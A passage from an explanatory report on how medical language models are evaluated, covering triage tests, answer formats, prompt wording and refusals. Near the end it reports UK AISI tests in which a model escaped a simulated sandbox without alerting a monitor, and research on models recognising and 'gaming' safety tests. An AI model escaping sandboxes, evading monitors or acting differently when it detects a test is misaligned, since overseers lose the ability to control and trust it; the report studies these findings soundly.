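Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for, compared with 57% after receiving a randomly chosen one. The diagnoses it gave were about equally accurate, with 65% right after a requested fact and 67% after a random one. The sample was small enough that even the difference in how often it answered could be due to chance.

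A separate comparison shows why more options don't always make a model more useful. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With all three options, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong. If deferring is worth 0, a correct diagnosis 1 and a wrong one $-c$, the three options are better only when

$$78-30c>105-32c,\quad\text{that is, when } c>13.5$$

A wrong diagnosis would have to do more than 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good. This ratio is partly an artefact of the test, because the 25 requests that Qwen made when no facts remained ended without a diagnosis. In a clinic, there would nearly always be something else to ask.

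Deferring works better when a model can identify its doubtful cases. The agent in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* scored 90% on a seven-disease test built from MIMIC-IV. When it kept only cases in which its diagnosis was highly consistent, it retained 49.4% of all cases and got 98.9% of those right. If those figures come from the same seven-disease test, it would also have been right in about 81% of the cases it deferred. Whether deferring them is worthwhile depends on how busy the doctors are and how dangerous mistakes would be.

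### When a person relays the facts

So far, the record or simulated patient has answered whatever the model asked. When the user is a real person, help can fail in three ways. The model may not ask about the swollen calf. It may ask, but the woman may not tell it because she misreads the question or thinks her leg is irrelevant. Or it may suggest an embolism, but she may not understand and go to bed instead of to hospital. A novice seeking help with laboratory biology could have the same problems.

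The best evidence on this comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK acted out written scenarios as if they were the patient at home. The ten scenarios included a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

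| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using the models, but the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action.

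The middle row of the table helps show where the loss occurred. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 points between the model working alone and the model in conversation. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

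Part of this may come from the scoring, which passed any answer with at least one relevant condition and so favoured longer lists. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed only 1.33. But participants' selections were hardly better than the full set of suggestions they had received. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, compared with 34.0% of those the models mentioned.

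Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The published counts don't separate the cases where the model failed to ask from those where it asked and got no useful answer.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as they received more details. Two others gave too much weight to a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the models advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

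### Why simulated users missed the problem

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 simulated conversations, with the same scenarios and three assistants as before. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3%, well above the human participants on both measures.

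Simulated users' scores also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where there was no useful relationship.

One likely reason is that the simulated users were too alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of assistant and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. People given the same scenario write different first messages, leave out different symptoms and react differently to advice. A model playing the patient can probably also pick out the relevant symptoms and recognise a correct suggestion more easily than a lay person, because it has a good deal of medical knowledge.

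Examination questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using the models. The models usually passed when given 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard medical test. In several scenarios, they scored above 80% on the related questions while the people using them scored below 20%.

### Newer models and real patients

The three assistants all date from 2024, so we can't infer from the trial how people would fare with the models of late 2026. Better medical knowledge would make little difference to naming conditions, because the 2024 models already did this correctly 94.9% of the time on their own. It could help more with choosing a course of action, which they got right only 56.3% of the time. The largest improvement could come from a model that asks about missing symptoms and ends with one clear instruction. Newer models' higher examination scores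 don't show whether they do this well enough for ordinary users, because that depends on how they behave in conversation.

The participants were also acting. Someone with a painful calf might mention it more readily than someone who has only read about one, or might be too frightened to describe anything clearly.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which AMIE, Google's conversational system, interviewed people with real complaints before urgent primary care appointments at a Boston hospital. Of the 114 people who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. Physicians watched every chat live and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six chats. AMIE made up one statement. In 33 of 44 visits, doctors who had looked through the chat in advance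 said it helped them prepare.

This is an encouraging sign that patients will answer a chatbot's questions, but zero stops in 98 chats is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study. There was no comparison group, so a printed questionnaire might have helped the doctors as much. The patients then saw a doctor, who could ask about anything the chat had missed and explain what to do. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to do themselves. To test AMIE on the same problem, researchers would have to assign some people to the chatbot and others to their usual sources, then check where each person decided to go for care.

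## How the answer format changed the result of a triage test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's health questions, including how soon to see a doctor. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai began testing it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the team (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. In March, a second team replied that the test had caused the failures by making the model answer with a letter. When the second team repeated the experiment on the original cases, the model did better when it had to answer with a letter than when it answered in prose.

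### The four vignettes behind the headline

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels:

- A: home monitoring is enough
- B: an appointment within a few weeks
- C: a medical visit within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency department, immediately

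For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The researchers ran every vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

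Only four vignettes had D as the single accepted answer, and they described two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Four vignettes under 16 conditions gave 64 responses, and 33 of them were C, which is where the 51.6% comes from.

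In Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 responses with test findings and 15 of 16 without. It under-triaged the diabetic patient in 5 of 16 responses with laboratory results and none of 16 without. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of these 33 errors.

Running each vignette 16 times adds little evidence about emergencies in general. An anonymous reviewer made this point in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), noting that the variations mostly left the answers unchanged, so the researchers had not really stress-tested the system 960 times. During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged these correctly in all 128 responses. Pooling them with the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%,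 but neither rate is the true one, because the result depends on which emergencies the tester chooses.

The asthma result is still worrying. ChatGPT Health's explanations described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning, then discounted it because the patient could speak in full sentences. With the diabetic patient, it sometimes treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, which may be why it did worse with laboratory results than without them. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it identifies classic emergencies but does poorly when the danger comes from how the illness is likely to progress.

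Little of this detail reached the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but did not give the number of cases. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, called the under-triage systematic and advised patients not to use public language models for triage. An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners.

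### When a friend says it's nothing serious

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether a comment from a friend or relative would sway the advice, an effect known as anchoring. In the vignettes with two accepted levels, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide uncertainty interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

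The abstract attributes this to family or friends minimising the symptoms. But of the 40 shifts, eight of which occurred without a comment, only 21 were towards less urgent care. The comments clearly made the advice less stable, but some were false alarms, and the published figures don't separate these from false reassurance, so they don't show how much reassurance alone lowered the urgency of the advice.

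The practical effect was also modest, since 30 of the 32 shifts after a comment stayed within the levels the physicians had accepted. Among vignettes whose only accepted answer was C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (15 of 112 responses) than without one (20 of 112), but chance could explain the difference.

### The first reply: forced letters cause the failures

The second team, based mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, has published several versions of its reply. The current version, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), contains two experiments. A version published in March contained only the first. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the team's region, so they tested other models through APIs.

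For the first experiment, the researchers had language models write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% under constraints like those in the original test and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient messages in prose. The two conditions differed in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring a letter as the answer.

A narrower test isolated the effect of answer format. The researchers gave each model the same asthma case, asking it to answer with a letter in 25 runs and in prose in another 25. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

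| Model | Forced letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models scored between 0% and 24% when they answered with a letter and 100% when they answered in prose. In smaller tests, no other constraint, including the ban on clarifying questions and the 150-word limit, had a comparable effect.

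This is strong evidence that requiring a letter answer *can* cause a failure, but it comes from one case in one wording. When the researchers still required a letter but replaced the structured case with a very short patient message, all five models recommended emergency care in all five runs. With a longer patient-style message, Claude Opus fell from five correct runs out of five to none. The failures therefore depended on the combination of the letter requirement and the wording, though the patient messages also came with a different standing instruction.

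The researchers also ran some of the original prompts, and the results differed by model. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care under all 16 conditions. Claude Opus did so in all eight conditions without a comment from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight with a comment. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that comments didn't significantly affect under-triage by ChatGPT Health in their clear-cut cases, but that finding doesn't carry over to every model.

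### The replication on the original cases

The second experiment used all 60 original vignettes, in the version with a white male patient and no comment or obstacle. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied the wording and the answer format in a two-by-two design. The original wording has labelled fields and entries such as a glucose reading with its normal range and the word "HIGH". In the patient wording, the same man writes that his glucose is 320 and he is worried about his results. A physician on the team compared all 60 rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

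Six models answered each vignette both as a letter and in prose. A program could read the letters directly. Two language-model judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned each prose answer to a level from A to D. The table gives the share of answers within the accepted range, averaged over the two judges for prose answers.

| | Letter | Prose | Loss from prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% | 1.2 points |
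| Patient wording | 84.4% | 78.7% | 5.7 points |

If the answer format had the same effect regardless of wording, the two losses would be equal. The difference between them is the *interaction*:

$$(84.4-78.7)-(81.8-80.6)=4.5\text{ points}$$

The models answered the original wording in prose only once, but completed each of the other three conditions twice. On the matching 360 responses, the letter score was 81.4%, the loss was 0.8 points, and the interaction was 4.9 points.

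Patient wording raised the score by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered in prose. A tester who averaged the two results would find an increase of about a third of a point and conclude that wording hardly matters.

The 5.7-point loss is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001), whereas the small loss with the original wording easily could be (p = 0.81). But the researchers report no test of the interaction between wording and answer format, and their tests don't account for all six models answering the same 60 vignettes, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. The effect of format also varied a lot between models. With patient wording, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 12.5 points lower in prose and Claude Sonnet 10.4 points lower, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.7 points higher.

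A longer instruction could affect scores more than either wording or format. In a single run on the patient messages, the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the best result in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7% with the same instruction, 15 points lower than when it only chose a letter.

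### The same four emergencies in four formats

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the six models under-triaged the two emergency patients, so the next table reports this separately. Where the judges disagreed about the prose answers, the table gives both counts.

| Vignette | Original wording, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient wording, letter | Patient wording, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
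| Asthma, with findings | 0 of 12 | 1 or 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 5 or 4 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 12 | 5 or 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 9 or 6 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **20.8%** | **50.0%** |

Answering in prose worsened the emergency results by 19 points with the original wording and 29 points with the patient's. Format therefore mattered even with the original wording, where overall accuracy fell only slightly.

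The 50.0% is close to the original 51.6% only by coincidence. The original figure comes from a different system, ChatGPT Health, which answered with letters under 16 conditions. In the one condition that the replication used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four vignettes. It got the symptom-only asthma case right in that condition but wrong in the other 15.

Missing facts also contributed to the errors. The symptom-only vignettes leave out the test results but keep the same correct answer, so the remaining facts may not support the certainty that answer requires. Across all 60 vignettes, prose accuracy with patient wording was 84.7% with the test results and 72.6% without them. With the original prompt, the figures were 86.7% and 76.9%. The diabetic patient's missing glucose reading is also a little artificial, since someone with diagnosed type 1 diabetes would normally be able to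 measure it.

### How a conditional plan becomes a miss

When answering in prose, the models typically told that patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice. The judges often took "be seen today" as the main recommendation and scored it as C, which counted as under-triage because the answer key required D.

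The scale makes this problem worse because it has no level for same-day care. The nearest choices are a doctor within 24–48 hours (C) and the emergency department now, so a judge has to round same-day advice up or down. On the four emergency vignettes, the judges gave 48 under-triage labels to prose answers with patient wording, and all of them were C.

In the fuller version of the vignette, the patient's glucose and ketones are both high, so he would go to the emergency department if he followed the plan. But he might not follow it. Many people in the trial by Bean and colleagues failed to act on a model's correct suggestions, and a plan with several conditions may be harder to follow than an instruction to go now. The C label understates the quality of the advice, but a tester would need to observe patients to know by how much.

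In a keyword count of the 720 prose answers to patient messages, 60% included such a plan, making more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. The answers also included at least one question for the patient in 37% of cases, but the patient can't reply in a test that ends after one message.

The judges also disagreed about what the prose answers meant. One judge counted one of the six answers for the diabetic patient without results, in the original wording, as a recommendation for emergency care, while the other counted five. Over all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to the first judge and 25% according to the second. The judges disagreed on 11.5% of all prose answers to patient messages, so their disagreements were concentrated in the emergencies, where the result mattered most.

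To check the judges, a physician on the team labelled 24 answers, including many deliberately chosen for their difficulty, without seeing the judges' labels. The physician then re-examined 15 contested answers, assessing separately what the model had recommended and what would have been appropriate. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended in all 15 cases, but the recommendation the physician considered appropriate fell within the original answer key in only six. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about which medical advice was appropriate rather than how to interpret the model's answers.

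The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and considered C appropriate in both sampled answers about the symptom-only emergencies. If the answer key had accepted C for the asthma patient, 28 of the 33 original misses would disappear, leaving 5 misses in 32 responses about the diabetic patient, or 16%.

However, only one physician, who was also a co-author, did the audit, and the sample was small and unrepresentative. Three physicians had assigned the original labels using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. The audit is a good reason to have more emergency doctors review the asthma case, but it doesn't show that the original label was wrong.

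Other evidence suggests that models also under-triage breathing problems outside this vignette. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, among 50 high-risk responses per model to patients' respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases and the marking differ from those in the dispute, so these rates can't show which format gives the right answer.

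### Looking inside smaller models

The answers alone don't show whether asking for a letter changes how a model processes the case or only how it chooses an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated this in three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each one. A single number in a list rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns many thousands of components, called features, and rebuilds each list from the few that are active. Some features respond to a recognisable subject. To find medical features in the two larger models, the researchers compared the patient messages with 30 everyday questions, such as how often to feed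 a puppy, and kept features that were active for the patient messages but rarely for the everyday questions. For the smallest model, they used medical features from earlier work.

The researchers then gave each model the same patient message with and without a request at the end to choose a lettered answer. The medical features were active while the model read the case in both versions, but inactive at the last token before it chose a letter. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions supplied more than 91% of the measurable direct influence on the letters at that token.

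The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether emergency care was an accepted answer. The probe's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | While reading the case (letter / prose) | Just before answering (letter / prose) |
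|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear near the choice of answer. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that part of the evidence follows from the set-up. These models process text from left to right, and the request for a letter came after the case, so it couldn't change the numbers they computed for the case.

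The probe results also don't explain why models answer differently in letters and in prose, because information about urgency faded by a similar amount before both kinds of answer. When the researchers altered the features linked to the format in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 letter choices changed, so the features may accompany the format effect without causing it.

Whether models scored higher with letters or in prose depended on the model. With patient wording, the smaller Gemma scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in prose, while the larger Gemma scored 81.7% with letters and 71.7% in prose. Qwen also did better with letters (75.0% against 68.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

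The smaller Gemma did worse with letters largely because of which letter each option had. In 14 cases that it got wrong only with letters, it chose seeing a doctor in the next few weeks when the patient needed to see one within 24–48 hours. When the researchers tried the 23 other ways of assigning the four options to letters, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its score in prose. Its choice tended to follow an option's content when the letter changed, so it wasn't just choosing B every time. Rearranging the options barely affected the other two models.

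Conditional advice explained little of the difference in these models. When the judges could use a fifth label for answers that did not commit to a triage level, they agreed on it for four of the larger Gemma's 60 answers, two of Qwen's and none of the smaller Gemma's. This label is much narrower than the keyword count that gave 60% for the newer models, because that count also included answers with a clear main recommendation.

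Jialei Sheng, the co-author who did the clinical validation for the replication, also reviewed 16 of these answers, including one about the symptom-only asthma patient. Sheng judged the model's hedging inappropriate and thought the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation. That answer was not from the replication, and "urgent" need not mean the emergency department, but the comment is another reason to be careful about dismissing the original label.

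### What the replication can't separate

Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They now write that the evidence doesn't support this in general, and that their design doesn't establish that failures come from the format rather than from the model's capability. They added the word "measured" to the title, but the title still contains the phrase "not model capability", which is stronger than what they now conclude.

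The main difficulty is that the models wrote a new answer for each format. When a model chose D for the diabetic patient but recommended same-day care in prose, the request for a letter might have made its advice more urgent, or the model might have rounded the same advice up to a more urgent letter. The researchers at one point describe the advice as identical, but they never obtained a letter and a prose recommendation in the same answer to a patient message. Asking the model to choose a letter after writing its prose answer would help distinguish these explanations, though the second request could also change its advice.

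The two letter conditions also differed in that the model had to explain its choice and state its confidence with the original wording, but had to give only the letter with patient wording. This difference could account for some of the 4.5-point interaction. Mistakes by the judges could affect only the prose scores, because nobody had to interpret the letters.

For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it gives no reason to doubt this result.

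A peer reviewer had already raised the central objection, suggesting that Ramaswamy and colleagues let the model respond freely and then assign its answers to the four levels. They replied that requiring a letter makes scoring reproducible and less subjective. They kept the format but acknowledged as a limitation that open-ended answers might contain hedged advice with several contingencies. The replication partly supports their defence, since two judges reading the same free-text answers produced under-triage rates of 46% and 25%.

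They also argued that their results were probably optimistic, because real patients would describe their problems less completely than the vignettes did. The replication doesn't settle this, since its patient messages changed the style but kept every fact. Models answering with letters scored slightly higher on these messages. Patients who leave something out are a harder case, and a fair test would have to let the model ask for the missing information.

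## How the wording of the request and signs of a test change the answer

The triage replication rewrote the patients' cases and changed the answer format. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts and the marking the same and changed only what the model was asked to do. It used the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals who had nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose.

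The evaluation covered six phases of cancer care: work-up (choosing examinations), diagnosis, staging (judging how far the cancer has spread), treatment, side effects and follow-up. In each of 941 situations, 30 models saw only what the doctors knew at that point. The request came in three versions. In the staging phase, for example, the broad version asked for the patient's current status and the next clinical step. The focused version asked for the stage of the cancer. The detailed version listed everything the answer should cover, including the tumour, lymph node and metastasis categories and the evidence for them.

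The main measure was decision quality, scored from 0 to 100. Compared with the focused request, the broad request lowered decision quality in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. The detailed request raised it in 28 models, with a median gain of 2.2 points across all 30.

With the broad request, decision quality fell in 88% of work-up answers and 76% of follow-up answers, but it stayed the same in 85% of diagnosis answers. A pathology report usually settles the diagnosis, so the wording matters little in that phase. A good work-up is a list, and a model tends to leave things out when it has to infer what the list is for. One answer to the broad request omitted the biopsy, the search for distant spread and the routine blood tests, all of which appeared in the answer to the focused request.

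More detail barely improved staging scores, and even the best model scored only 56. The models mostly applied the staging rules wrongly, which a checklist can't correct.

### Marks for things nobody asked for

The broad request did not ask for most of what the answer key required. Suppose the key for the woman with the embolism has five items: name the clot, start a blood thinner, check her kidneys, assess her risk of bleeding and choose a ward. A good doctor asked "what next?" might say "it's a clot, start a blood thinner" and score 40%. Zhang and colleagues accept that a lower score on the broad request means the answer covered their criteria less completely, not necessarily that it was wrong.

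The 10.5 points reflect a real weakness if a busy doctor will type "what next?" and rely on the model to mention the kidneys. If the doctor wants only the next action, the score understates the model's ability.

The scoring rule also favours long answers. A correct item earned 1 mark, an omitted item 0 and a wrong item −0.5 (partly correct items earned half a mark). A model that attempts an item and gets it right with probability $p$ therefore expects

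$$p-0.5(1-p)$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one-third. A request that lists every item encourages the model to attempt them all, and the marks reward it for guesses that are more likely wrong than right.

The detailed request lowered the separate scores for faithfulness to the patient's record in 28 of the 30 models and for adherence to safety requirements in 19. In one case, it led a model to add a useful grading of the patient's inflamed mouth lining. But the model also reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that it was still under way. A tester who published only the scores for decision quality would conclude that the detailed request had helped.

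### The same wrong diagnosis from a doctor or a neighbour

A request can also include someone's opinion, like the friend's reassurance in the triage test. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models all the facts of 1,035 cases over several turns and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the models that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked them to reconsider. The opinion contained no new facts about the patient.

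On 99 skin cases, the models' average accuracy was 34.1% after the clinicians' advice and 61.0% after the neighbours'. The clinicians' advice hurt every model more than the neighbours' advice did on all five datasets. The neighbours' advice probably did little harm, since the models averaged 62.2% on the skin cases without advice, though under slightly different instructions.

These gaps overstate the effect of the source, because the two conditions also differed in other wording and each had its own preceding conversation. In a control with GPT-5-mini, Fang and colleagues changed only the description of who gave the advice. Accuracy was 64.9% when the advice was attributed to clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to neighbours, a gap of about 7 points. The same model's gap in the main experiment was about twice as large, at 14 points when the dataset results are weighted by size.

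A model may be right to trust clinicians more than neighbours. Suppose it puts the chance of an embolism at 70% and of pneumonia at 20%, and clinicians then say pneumonia. If clinicians say this for 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of embolism patients, their opinion multiplies the odds of pneumonia over embolism by eight, and the model should change its answer. If neighbours say it for 15% and 10% of those patients, the odds rise by only half, so embolism remains more likely and the model should keep its answer. The clinicians' opinion should count for less if they have only read the same facts as the model. But all the advice in this comparison was wrong, so trusting clinicians more than neighbours would have reduced accuracy.

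The drop is so large in some models that it is harder to justify. Med42-8B, a small model trained for medicine, scored 44.4% on the skin cases when the advice came from neighbours and 2.0% when it came from clinicians. On the largest dataset, all four medical models had wider gaps than the three general ones. Medical training may have made them more deferential, but the comparison can't establish this because the models differ in many other ways.

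Advice could also help. In another control, the advice named both the correct and the wrong diagnosis without saying who supported which, and GPT-5-mini scored 82.9%, compared with 59.4% when the advice named only the wrong one. Naming the correct diagnosis works partly like including it in a list of answer options. The staff diagnoses in the *Science* study's emergency records could have helped or misled the models in the same way.

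### Spacing, separators and capital letters

Much of the earlier research on wording tested changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which changes in spacing, separators and capitalisation shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits that line of work to Sclar and colleagues, who studied open models that saw a few worked examples before each question. They argued that a single prompt format can misstate a model's quality. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrases changed the ranking of models in a study of 20 models and 39 tasks, and that scores for Llama-2-70B-chat differed by 45 points between the best and worst prompts.

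These figures compare the best and worst prompts, and that gap grows as a tester tries more prompts. Someone who picks one reasonable prompt should expect a smaller error.

More capable models also seem less sensitive to format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that requiring answers in a structured format such as JSON could severely harm weaker models' performance while leaving strong models unaffected. It cites another 2026 comparison in which most closed models lost little or nothing. These findings fit Hu and Frank's results and make the 76 points a poor guide to today's leading models, although the triage replication showed that format can still matter.

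Some of the apparent loss has nothing to do with reasoning. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 responses from four models, with five ways of specifying the output format, and found that much of the difference in accuracy came from answers the marking program could not read. If $u$ is the share of readable answers and $a$ is the accuracy among them, then

$$\text{score}=u\,a$$

A model with $a=80\%$ scores 78% when 98% of its answers are readable and 56% when 70% are. The 22-point difference doesn't measure how well the model solves the problems, and a better marking program might recover most of it.

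Random variation can also look like an effect of wording. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as simulated patients, 30 times for each prompt. Between two runs of an identical prompt, a third of the patients moved to a different category of depression. A tester who ran two wordings once each could easily have attributed that change to the wording. A diagnosis would probably vary less than a fictional patient's mood, which has no single right answer, but the remedy is still to run each wording several times and compare the differences between wordings with the differences between runs of the same wording.

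### When the model declines

Wording also affects whether the model answers at all. Asked how much of a blood thinner is dangerous, a model might answer a user who says she is a pharmacist and refuse one who gives no reason. The refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. If it refuses a share $f$ of the questions and has accuracy $a$ on the rest, a test that marks refusals as failures gives

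$$\text{score}=(1-f)\,a$$

A model that refuses 60% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly scores 32%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 32% right.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes tests of whether a second AI system can catch a model doing something it shouldn't. In one, testers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

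The 45% escape rate excludes the runs that Mythos 5.2 refused, which were 64% of the total. Counting those as failures gives $0.36\times0.45$, or about 16%. The 16% estimates how often this version would escape if given the same instruction. The 45% is closer to what a version without refusals could do, but may not match it, because the refused runs might have been harder or easier than the rest.

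The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused most of the time. Safeguards such as filters are separate from a model's trained tendency to refuse. In a post on incidents during its own testing, Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards of its released products. This can leave the trained refusals in place, so developers also test versions trained not to refuse. The extra training could change what a model can do, so testers should check that both versions score about the same on harmless problems of similar difficulty.

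Refusal rates also change from one model to the next. In tests that asked models to help with AI safety research, UK AISI found almost no refusals from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, although refusals had been frequent in earlier rounds. If a test counted refusals as failures, scores could rise between rounds with no gain in ability. Outright refusals are easy to count, but deliberately vague answers are much harder to tell from ignorance.

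### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model might also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that leading models could reliably distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests far better than its predecessors did, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

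Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. The finding came from a laboratory called Neo Research, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

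Being able to recognise a test when asked differs from thinking about it unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both in four models from 2025. The figures most often quoted for Anthropic's 2026 models concern unprompted thoughts, and they count different things:

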